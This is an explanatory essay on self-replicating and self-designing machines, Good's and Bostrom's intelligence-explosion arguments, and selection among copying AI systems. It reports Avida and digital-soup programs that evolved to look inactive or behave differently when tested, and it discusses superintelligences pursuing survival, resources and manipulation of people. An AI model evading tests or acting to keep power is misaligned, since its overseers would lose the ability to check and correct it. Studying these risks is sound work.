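# Self-replicating machines that design their successors, and whether machine intelligence can outrun human planning

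## What self-replicating, evolving and self-designing machines are

A self-replicating machine is a physical machine or a program that makes working copies of itself from what its surroundings supply. Writers have speculated about such machines since the late 1600s. A later idea is that machines might also design successors more capable than themselves. Machines that could do both might come to drive their own development, which might then run ahead of anything people can plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, following a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, takes this possibility seriously. Whether he is right depends partly on whether the machines can copy themselves, evolve or design, since a machine could have one of these abilities without the others.

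### Copying, evolving and designing

In an 1860 review of *On the Origin of Species*, Asa Gray, an American botanist and friend of Charles Darwin, compared living things with boats, which people alter a little at a time, and briefly imagined that boats could breed. The passage appears in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), a history by the researchers Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin. Gray's idea can be extended to a boat that gathers timber from the shore and builds other boats.

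A boat that only copies itself builds another just like it, flaws included. A boat that evolves builds boats that differ slightly from it and pass their differences on. Those that stay afloat longest and gather the most timber leave the most descendants, so after many generations the fleet floats better, though nobody worked out why. This is blind evolution, which works through variation, inheritance and selection, with no designer looking ahead. A boat that designs its successors would work out from its own voyages that a deeper keel would steady it, so it could build a boat with one without first losing many boats to worse designs.

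Some cases fall between evolution and self-design. In *The Next Evolution*, the last chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin consider a parent machine that copies everything it has learned into its offspring. This is quicker than waiting for useful random changes, but the parent still hasn't designed anything.

In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, their opening chapter, Taylor and Dorin define a self-reproducing machine as one that can collect and process raw materials and then manufacture a copy of itself "within a defined range of environments". The more its surroundings provide, the simpler the machine can be. A self-copying boat that finds sawn planks on the beach needs no sawmill, and a computer virus needs hardly any machinery because the infected computer supplies it. A report that a machine has copied itself therefore means little without an account of what its surroundings supplied.

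Copying alone could not make development self-driving, however fast it went, because copies keep the original's flaws. If a leaky boat were copied exactly, every copy would leak. In 1833, the German-born inventor John Adolphus Etzler proposed machines that would cast the parts for more machines, and he expected their number to grow tenfold every year. Taylor (2023) recovered this scheme from obscurity in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*. All the machines would have been built to Etzler's plans, so any improvement would have required a person to change those plans.

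Evolution improves machines without a planner, but a person can still set the direction by choosing which machines reproduce. A shipwright could do this with self-replicating boats, but if the boats that reproduce are just those that survive at sea, nobody sets the direction.

Designing is a separate ability, because a machine could be a brilliant designer and build nothing. People would then decide whether to build its designs, so development would still depend on them. If the machine can also build, it makes a better designer, which makes the next. Copying then matters a good deal, because every copy of a good designer can work on the following design, and copying software takes almost no resources.

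Researchers call such a loop, in which AI helps to build a better AI that is better at building the next, recursive self-improvement. Good used the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in capability that the loop might produce. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, described a recursive system as one that "gets better at getting better", and distinguished it from simpler things that programs already did. A virus that rewrites its code to hide from detection software modifies itself without improving. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and tests variants of a solution, improves the solution but not its own way of searching. Buying more memory is not recursive either, but engineering a faster kind of memory would be.

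Yampolskiy also expected a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns. Whether it would is better left open than made part of the definition, because a system can improve itself repeatedly and still run out of improvements. His example is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Yampolskiy also allowed for an indirect form of self-improvement, in which several AI systems, or people and programs together, build the next system.

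### From Butler's letter to machines that design their offspring

Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate farming sheep in New Zealand, applied Darwin's 1859 theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which the pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. In his account, machines are selected for their usefulness to people, as animals are by natural selection. Butler thought human selection was faster than natural selection but less reliable, because people make mistakes. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

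Butler acknowledged that machines do not breed. They depend on people to build, feed and repair them, so he expected them to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs. The dependence would last until machines had reproductive organs, and he noted that machinery was already making machinery. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude to machines has already begun.

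Butler came back to the difficulty in the "Book of the Machines", three chapters of his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, where he argued that machines reproduce collectively. Hardly any machine exists that other machines did not help to make, and a complicated one is more like a city than an animal. A plant that needs a bee to pollinate it still reproduces, and only some of the ants in a colony breed. By the same reasoning, people are the reproductive organs of machines. He added that few creatures produce their own kind directly, since a butterfly lays an egg and not a butterfly, though he granted that machines had so far only "the germ of a true reproductive system". People put endless labour into making machines breed better because they believe it serves their interest, he argued, so the improvements pile up without anyone having chosen where they lead.

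In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the takeover of the human race by machines an "obviously absurd theory" and said he had first worked it out "for mere fun". The argument has to be judged separately from his own view of it. Its weak point is that his machines evolve only as dog breeds do, with human engineers supplying the variations, usually on purpose, and human buyers doing the selecting. The stronger part is about incentives. People can each make sensible choices about individual machines and still, without any of them choosing it, become collectively dependent on machines.

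Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described how machines could evolve without people selecting them. In "Ye Machine", a paper he wrote for a Cambridge discussion club around 1867, he imagined a device whose brain was a set of wheels joined by bands. The machine learned by association: whenever two wheels turned together, the band between them tightened, so that later one would tend to turn the other. Such a machine might also make others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. Marshall pointed out that natural selection needs only "purely mechanical agencies". He also gave his machine a second layer of circuitry for reasoning about future events. Few people heard the paper, and it was not published until 1994.

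Marshall's machine could evolve and think ahead, but he left the design of its offspring to chance. Machines that plan their offspring arrived with the American pulp magazines. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of the 2020 history, describes "Automata", a 1929 story by the British writer S. Fowler Wright. In the story, invention accelerates until machines reproduce, design their own offspring and no longer need people to service them, and humanity dies out. In Wright's telling, only a war that destroyed the world's machinery could have prevented this.

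In *The Last Evolution*, Campbell (1932) made the mechanism quicker and more explicit. When invaders attack Earth, the machines that live alongside humanity take a day to build F-1, a thinking machine that combines their knowledge with that of humans. F-1 turns a human scientist's half-formed idea about hydrogen into a new source of energy and builds F-2 around it. F-2 judges its own type better, so it dismantles F-1 instead of repairing it. F-2 then builds a ruler machine, and later an intelligence made of pure force. One of the last two people alive remarks that machines "change far more swiftly than life", which they do by skipping the generations of failures that selection needs. But even in Campbell's hopeful version, a designer cleverer than any human does not know what it is about to make. The first intelligence of force that F-2 makes turns on it at once, and F-2 has to destroy it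 and try again.

These stories are evidence only of how early the idea arrived, and it stayed in fiction for a long time. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) surveyed the literature from Butler onwards and knew of no serious scientific investigation of self-designing machines, although work on self-repairing and evolving machines was well under way.

### Three ways to surpass human planning

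Human planning here means people's ability to decide in advance, foresee and steer how machines develop. Machine intelligence might surpass it in three senses, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

Machines might plan better than people do, so that if both were asked to design the next machine, the machine's design would be better. This advantage in skill would still leave people free to read the machine's design and reject it.

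People might be unable to foresee what machines will make. Wright compared them to the first ape to draw branches together for shelter, which could not have imagined a cathedral dome. Blind evolution can also produce such surprises, even if the machines are not very clever. In Anatoly Dneprov's 1958 story "Crabs on the Island", an inventor releases a small metal-eating robot on a desert island so that its descendants will compete and become better weapons, which they do. None of the robots could out-plan him, but he has not thought of the metal in his false teeth, and a large robot detects it and kills him.

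People might also lose control of the process, which is the subject of Butler's letter. The steam engines of 1863 had no plans, but he complained that people could not bring themselves to stop building and tending them. People can also fail to foresee what a process will produce and still keep some control over it, so long as they control something it needs. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work of making robots, but the formula for their living material is kept in a safe, and when the robots revolt it is the only thing the humans have left to bargain with.

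A machine can fit one of these senses without fitting the others, so evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. A machine that beats engineers at designing chips plans better than they do, at least about chips, but people may still decide whether to make the chips.

There are four main views of where this leads. Bostrom, like Good, sees a real prospect of an explosion driven by machine designers, which would outpace both evolution and human engineers. Others think selection among copying machines is the driving force, and that it could escape human control even if none of the machines were much good at design. A third group expects people to go on directing development because they set the goals and own the factories. A fourth expects a gradual handover, much as Butler described, in which people give up control themselves because each step benefits them. People disagree about whether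 a machine can build something more capable than itself, a question John von Neumann addressed in the 1940s with his theoretical self-reproducing automaton, and about whether each generation speeds up the next or the work gets harder. They also disagree about how much of their successors AI systems already design, whether those systems can now copy themselves unaided, and how far machines can currently build the factories, robots and chips they would need. Finally, they disagree about whether people can foresee what machine designers will make and set effective limits on it.

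## Why Bostrom expects machine designers to outdo evolution and human planning

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

I. J. Good, who had served as a statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, needed only a few sentences for the argument that Bostrom later built on. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has four steps:

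1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also answered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who argued on British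 television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that building one would be uneconomical, but he thought, without explaining the figure, that anyone who could do it could probably have an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

The fourth step follows from the third only if a machine that designs better than people can also design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that it can, because a machine built by people is no better than the best machine people can design. If it can improve on the best human design, it can therefore design something better than itself.

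A harder problem is that Good compared his machine with any one person, and no one person designs a modern computer. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, similarly defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not single intellects. A machine could fit this definition and design better than any single engineer, but still design worse than ten thousand engineers working together. To start an intelligence explosion, it would have to design better than the organisation that built it. Bostrom's case therefore depends heavily on copying, because a machine that designs better than any engineer can be copied ten thousand times.

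Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into parts so that a critic would have to choose which one to reject. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

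A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include disasters such as nuclear war, lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. If intelligent machines turn out to be too hard to improve, that is not a defeater, and his argument is wrong. People who expect to stay in charge by refusing to build certain machines are relying on a defeater, and can accept the rest of his argument.

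Bostrom argued in 1998 that people would probably not hold back from developing superintelligence. He thought that each step towards it was profitable, that armies wanted it as well as companies, and that there was no natural stopping point. He allowed that strong political opposition might form once machines approached human-level intelligence, but thought development might well continue even then, because those who wanted it could prevent a collective ban.

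The step from AI to AI+ needs what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought that machine learning and artificial evolution probably were extendible.

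The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regarded this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis need not hold forever, since a hundred or so large enough steps would reach AI++. It could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

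### Evolution, engineers and machine designers

Bostrom's view is appealing largely because people already seem to be outdoing evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, and Chalmers inferred that people, who have forethought, should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared the situation to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

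Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explained in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* why evolution is an inefficient way to make minds. Evolution does not select specifically for intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Much selection goes into the arms race between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even though a very different design would be much better.

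An engineer who wanted to breed intelligent programs could avoid most of this waste. The engineer could select for intelligence alone, make the tests gradually harder, and temporarily accept worse designs to escape a dead end. Computers run on electricity, so the engineer would not have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, and a large part of natural selection may have gone into producing that chemistry.

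A machine designer would have the engineer's foresight and several advantages of its own. One is speed, since an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, as Bostrom (2009) noted in *Superintelligence*, a short essay written five years before his book of that name. Another is that it can be copied. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) expected artificial minds to become numerous soon after somebody built the first, because copying them costs so little. A copied chip designer would start work with everything the original knew, whereas a firm hiring a human designer has to find someone with twenty years of education.

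Machines also have parts that a designer can edit. In 1998 Bostrom suggested that one AI might acquire a skill from another by loading the relevant program or network weights, without repeating the training. If one copy found a better way to lay out circuits, all the others could have it the same day. People can teach each other only slowly, and they can't add memory to their own brains. Unlike an engineer who improves a bridge, a machine that improves machine designers produces a better designer, which can then do the same. Good's argument depends on this loop.

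Speed alone could give machines a large advantage. Bostrom used the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind that has about the same abilities as a human mind but runs much faster. He calculated that if computers kept doubling in speed every two years, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of reaching human level. At that rate, a century of design work would take a year, except where the designers had to wait for a factory or an experiment.

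Engineers outdo evolution because they have foresight, which evolution lacks, whereas machine designers would outdo engineers mainly by having more time, more colleagues and better memories. Bostrom also expected machines to have better mental architectures and learning methods. He thought these might matter even more than speed, but admitted that they were harder to predict. The well-supported part of his comparison is therefore that machines would have more of what engineers already have. That could be enough to outpace human planners, but it does not show that machines would have ideas no person could have.

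### How much the example of evolution proves

Shulman and Bostrom examined two ways evolution could support Bostrom's view. Engineers might re-run evolution on a computer, with programs in place of animals. Or, since a blind process produced intelligence, creating it might not be extremely hard, so engineers will probably find their own method.

To find out whether engineers could re-run evolution, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to cover other animals. They assumed that a computer would have to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. The computing needed for each neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000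 operations a second, and a realistic electrical model takes about 1.2 million. The most elaborate models take up to 10,000 times more than the electrical model, while a model that treats groups of neurons together might need only a few operations per neuron.

They put the total at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the bottom appears to be a thousand times too low, since the same inputs multiply out to about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the day performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, so a century at that pace would have brought the supercomputer to about 10³¹, still below the corrected lower end of the range.

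An engineer would not need to copy evolution's waste, so the real requirement could be much smaller. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the savings would cut the figure by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that this would be enough. That leaves the looser argument that a problem solved by a blind process cannot be extremely hard. As they acknowledged, this argument assumes that engineers are good at finding clever solutions, and evolution cannot be evidence for that.

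Both arguments also face the objection that the evolution of intelligence on Earth is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Every intelligent species that evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, even if this happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life.

Shulman and Bostrom's reply depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so someone who began undecided would conclude that easy evolution is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as nearly impossible evolution. This would answer the objection, but the assumption has a serious drawback. It would also make a person certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like them,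 provided they initially gave that idea any probability above zero.

Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people reason as though each were randomly drawn from all observers. Every evolved observer has intelligent ancestors, so having them is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. The evidence has to come from facts that observers need not have found, and Shulman and Bostrom looked at two. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from humans, and crows and elephants also developed impressive intelligence independently. Humans could have existed without any of this, so it suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is not extremely hard.

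The timing of evolution on Earth also suggests that intelligence required few very improbable steps. If it required several, then on the few planets where they all happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable, the gaps between steps tend to be about as long as the habitable time left after the last one. Earth probably has up to a billion years of habitable time left, a large part of its total, so there were probably fewer than eight such steps. The same model implies that at most one of them happened in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split.

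This reply defends only part of the argument. The timing limits how many improbable steps there were but doesn't show how improbable each was. Nervous systems evolved only once, so their evolution may have required extraordinary luck. Octopus brains may also work in a way that could never have led to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence gives the evolutionary argument moderate support under the self-sampling assumption and strong support under the self-indication assumption.

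Even if fully supported, the argument from evolution would extend only to human-level intelligence, because evolution has produced nothing cleverer. Bostrom therefore needs a separate reason to think that much greater intelligence is possible. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Brundage (2015) reports Bostrom's view that people are the dumbest animals capable of building a global community. That is plausible, because a species can start building a civilisation as soon as it is barely clever enough, and civilisation then moves too fast for evolution to add much intelligence. This view makes it unlikely that human intelligence is the maximum, but it does not show how hard the next step up would be.

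### Optimisation power, recalcitrance and the crossover

In the 2014 book Bostrom put the difficulty of the next step into a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement if recalcitrance stays the same. If recalcitrance doubles too, the speed does not change.

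Machine designers are special in this scheme because the effort to improve a system can come from the system itself as well as from people. Suppose a thousand engineers are working on a system that contributes as much as ten more. If its capability and contribution double, total effort rises from 1,010 engineers' worth to 1,020, an increase of 1%. If the system instead contributes as much as ten thousand engineers, doubling its contribution raises the total from 11,000 to 21,000, which nearly doubles the effort going into the next improvement. The system starts to contribute more than the people do at a thousand engineers' worth, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. The pace of improvement depends mostly on the number and skill of the people until the crossover, and mostly on the system after it, when each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.

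Bostrom classified the possible transitions from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence by how long they would take. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a guide for an online reading group on his book, lists a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. According to Brundage, Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but thought people should take the other two quite seriously. Which one occurs depends on whether recalcitrance rises faster than effort. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspected that research could one day hit "a kind of wall" of growing complexity.

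The ratio helps sort the considerations, but nobody can calculate with it yet because neither quantity has an agreed unit. Katja Grace also questioned whether effort matters as much as the ratio implies. She found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between how much money a technology receives and how fast it improves. This is a problem for Bostrom, though money is an imperfect measure of effort. A field that suddenly gets ten times the funding can't hire ten times as many of its best researchers, whereas a laboratory could copy its best machine researcher as often as its hardware allowed. The copies might still get in each other's way or all try the same idea, so a thousand of them might accomplish less than a thousand different researchers.

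People may still have control after the crossover, since they could do less than half of the work and still own the computers and be able to turn them off. Bostrom needs a further argument to show that machines that are better designers would also gain lasting control.

### From better plans to lasting power

That argument begins with the claim that generally intelligent machines would be more than tools. In 2000 Bostrom wrote that they would be able to act on their own initiative and make their own plans. In his 2009 essay he added that a superintelligence would be "super-effective at creating plans and strategies", and at persuading and manipulating people. Such a machine could use its abilities to decide what happens, as well as to design what others ask for.

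A good designer need not be a good strategist, however. Chalmers pointed out that the ability that can be used to improve itself may differ from the ability people care about. Programming might be self-improving, because a good enough programmer can write a program that programs better. The capacity to take over the world, one of his examples of something people care about, probably is not, so it would rise only as far as it is correlated with an ability that is. That correlation can be indirect, since a machine that designs brilliantly but has no talent for strategy could still matter if it can build another machine that is good at strategy.

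A small lead could then become a very large one if machines improve quickly. Bostrom argued in the 2014 book that a single project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were, and he called this a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose that two laboratories are six months apart. If going from human level to superintelligence takes ten years, the second laboratory is never far behind. If it takes a week, the first laboratory's machine becomes superintelligent almost six months before the second's reaches human level.

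In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a 2003 reply to his critics, Bostrom described how AIs could use self-replicating machines to carry out their plans. The sociologist Steve Fuller had accused him of assuming that elites make history, and wanted reasons to think that ordinary people would get hold of intelligent computers. Bostrom answered that even a few AIs might design molecular assemblers, hypothetical devices that build things molecule by molecule. The assemblers would copy themselves quickly and cheaply, then make other products, including weapons and computers to run more AI designers. His argument relied on theoretical work by the engineer Eric Drexler, and nobody had built such a device. Without one, a superintelligence would have to work through existing factories and the people who run them, which would be slower and give people more chances to object.

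Bostrom expects the power to last because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A machine built to cure diseases and one built to count blades of grass will both do better if they survive, keep their goals intact and acquire more resources. A wide range of superintelligent machines would therefore have a reason to stop rivals from catching up, and the leading machine would also be the best at planning how to do it.

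The economist Robin Hanson does not believe that one project could get so far ahead. He thinks intelligence is just a name for doing many mental tasks well with the help of many good modules, so there is "no one place to improve it". Innovations in different modules come from all over the world, and a single project would have to outdo everyone else at once. This is a strong objection to the idea of one dominant machine, but a much weaker one to the idea that machine designers as a group could outrun people, because thousands of competing projects could all hand their design work to machines. Bostrom allowed in 2009 that the transition might be gradual and involve many powers, but he still thought it would be pivotal.

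The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) writes that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom defended the hypothesis of a break in history, after which human fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. Bostrom expects machines to have great power, but he puts more weight on what people do before the break. In 2009 he wrote that humanity's future might one day depend on "the initial conditions we create", especially the goals people build into the first self-improving system. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he likewise left the choice of a superintelligence's original motives to its designers.

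The first move matters so much to Bostrom because he thinks almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Greater intelligence would not correct a machine's foolish goal, but would make the machine better at pursuing it. People may also get no second chance. In a fast takeoff, he wrote, humanity's fate "essentially depends on preparations previously put into place". So human planning still matters, but it has to come early, and it works only if the first goals survive a long series of redesigns.

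It also works only if the builders understand what they are building. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom preferred a mathematical route to machine intelligence, because programmers would have to understand their system deeply. He considered it undesirable to breed intelligence with genetic algorithms and huge amounts of computing, because that could succeed even if nobody knew why. People who took that route would make the first move without understanding it.

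### Whether the argument slides from possible to likely

The best-known complaint about how Bostrom argues comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was himself trying to build generally intelligent machines. In *Superintelligence*, a long review with the same main title as the book, Goertzel (2015) charged that Bostrom shows terrible outcomes to be possible and then discusses them as though he had shown them to be likely. As an example of a possibility nobody worries about, Goertzel wrote that the laws of thermodynamics would in principle allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. When Bostrom claims that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would seek survival and resources, Goertzel asked whether that meant 90% of them or 0.01%, and thought nobody knew enough to choose. He also noted that in a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom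 argues only that doom is plausible.

His more substantial point was that engineers will not pick a mind at random. They will build particular machines, teach them and work with them, and later machines will descend from those. So even if most possible minds are indifferent to people, that is little evidence that most of the minds people make will be.

The charge somewhat weakens Bostrom's claims about danger, but Goertzel accepted most of the case for machine designers. He agreed that self-improving machines are a very likely path to superintelligence and that their development would be very hard for people to predict. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted a gap of sixteen years between human-level AI and a technological singularity, and Goertzel, like Bostrom, expected a shorter one. Their only serious disagreement was over whether the result would probably be bad for humanity.

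The same slide could still have occurred in Bostrom's argument about designers, but he was cautious about dates. In a 2008 postscript to his 1998 paper, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50% and explained that making "the case for" something does not deny that there is a case against it. In 2003 he asked readers to accept only a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart people within fifty years. The best reply to Goertzel on Bostrom's behalf is that an outcome with enormous stakes deserves attention even if it is improbable. That is a good reason to study the possibility, but it does not support a prediction.

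Bostrom was much less cautious about what would follow human-level AI. In 2000 he wrote that people could predict "with great confidence" that machines would then vastly surpass any human. In 2014 he called human-level machines very likely if progress continued, with superintelligence coming "shortly thereafter". These predictions need evidence that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI, and an appeal to high stakes doesn't provide it.

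Part of this prediction has good support. If people can build one machine that designs as well as a good engineer, they can probably make it faster and run many copies of it. Such a large, fast workforce could outpace human designers even if its ideas were never better than a good engineer's. An explosion also requires each generation of machines to be able to improve on itself easily enough. In the same 2000 paper, Bostrom warned that improvements might get harder once researchers had made the easiest ones, and saw "no clear way of predicting which way it will go". His papers therefore give good reason to think it likely that machine designers would outpace human ones, but only possible that an explosion would follow.

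## Why selection among copying machines could escape human choice

Bostrom's intelligence explosion depends on machines that are good at design. Other researchers, several of them evolutionary biologists, think people could lose control of machine development well before such machines exist. They assume only that machines copy themselves imperfectly and compete for the resources they need to run. Evolution would then change the machines, possibly in ways nobody wanted, even if no machine had a plan.

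### What evolution requires

Evolution does not require living things. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that it happens wherever three conditions hold:

1. Replication: each copy inherits the features of whatever it came from.
2. Variation: some copies differ from the original.
3. Differential fitness: the differences affect how many further copies each one leaves.

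Suppose a million software agents fill all the computers available to them. Every day they copy themselves and the copies compete for the same million computers, so the average agent leaves one descendant. Then one agent is copied slightly wrong and doesn't record what it has done, and the time it saves lets it leave 5% more descendants than the others. The owners want the records, so for them the change is purely a loss. After n days, the ratio of agents that keep no records to agents that do is about 1.05ⁿ ÷ 1,000,000.

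| Day | Share of agents that keep no records |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.013% |
| 200 | 1.7% |
| 283 | 50% |
| 400 | 99.7% |

For the first five months, an owner who checked a hundred agents at random would most likely find nothing wrong. Two hundred and fifty days later, hardly any agents would still be keeping records. In practice, the first agent to stop keeping records might crash before it left any descendants, but the same change could happen again.

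The owners could prevent this by deciding for themselves which agents get computers. If they deleted every agent that kept no records, those agents' extra speed would give them no advantage.

Copying alone does not guarantee evolution. Software can copy itself perfectly, which leaves nothing to select, or it can be so fragile that any change breaks it. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) looked for programs that could copy themselves but not evolve. They used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Of 3 billion randomly generated programs, 170 could copy themselves and produce offspring that could do the same. After each had evolved for 1,000 generations, most had more than doubled their fitness, measured as copying speed, but about 3% had not. LaBar and colleagues also mention computer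 viruses, which copy themselves very well but seem not to evolve.

An engineer could build a self-replicating machine that never evolves, though von Neumann's theoretical automaton could pass changes on to its offspring. Today's AI systems vary a lot because developers constantly retrain and modify them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that these systems already meet the conditions for evolution, since people copy models, the copies vary, and people are more likely to reuse some variants than others. But in that description, people still do the copying and choosing.

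### Parasites, and programs that played dead

Much of the evidence on selection without human choice comes from programs evolving inside computers. More than thirty years ago Tom Ray designed Tierra, a digital world in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, with no goal or score set for them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes what followed. Parasites evolved that left out the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then new parasites evolved that preyed on the first ones. Cooperative programs also appeared, until cheating programs invaded them.

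Tierra's programs were far too simple to intend to cheat. Cheating spread because a program that lets a neighbour do part of its work has more time to reproduce. Tierra is good evidence that parasites can arise without anyone designing them, but it is little help in judging how dangerous they would be, because none of its programs could do anything outside Tierra.

An experiment in Avida is closer to the problem of controlling AI. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how programs cope with a high rate of mutation, which required stopping them from getting better at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

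Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria eventually noticed that he was using the same inputs in every test. The programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they appeared dead during tests but copied quickly otherwise.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster than its parent in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

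These programs had no awareness of being tested. Ofria's test deleted the mutants that looked fast, so the fast ones that survived were those that looked slow. His final fix is encouraging, but it worked because he could measure every program and delete any of them, which nobody can do with software on the open internet.

Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, found something similar in programs that nobody had written to copy themselves. He started with random 32-byte programs and let them mutate and interact in pairs. Programs that solved a polynomial correctly got to interact more often. Self-copying arose by chance and evolved alongside problem solving. When Richards penalized long running times, the programs evolved to behave differently when he checked their answers, even though they had no test to cheat. They became more likely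 to stop early during the check and to skip that stop when they met another program, which let them copy themselves.

### Evolvable AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had already applied this reasoning to the AI industry in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a chapter of his textbook, the AI Safety Book, explains how AIs meet the conditions: they differ from one another, later AIs keep some traits of earlier ones through learning or direct copying, and developers copy the AIs that seem most useful. According to *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the paper by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, Hendrycks thinks competition among companies and armed forces is already selecting AIs in this way. Hendrycks expects this to produce selfish AIs, meaning ones that further their own spread at the expense of others.

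Suppose one company requires a person to approve each of its AI's decisions, and a rival does not. If customers prefer the faster service, the cautious company must drop the approvals or lose business. Each manager makes a sensible choice, but the industry moves towards AIs that act alone, which perhaps none of the managers wanted. This adds a mechanism to Butler's argument about dependence by showing how competition can reduce human control. But a convenient AI is not necessarily selfish. Hendrycks's argument for selfish AIs requires traits that spread without pleasing the people who pay for the AIs.

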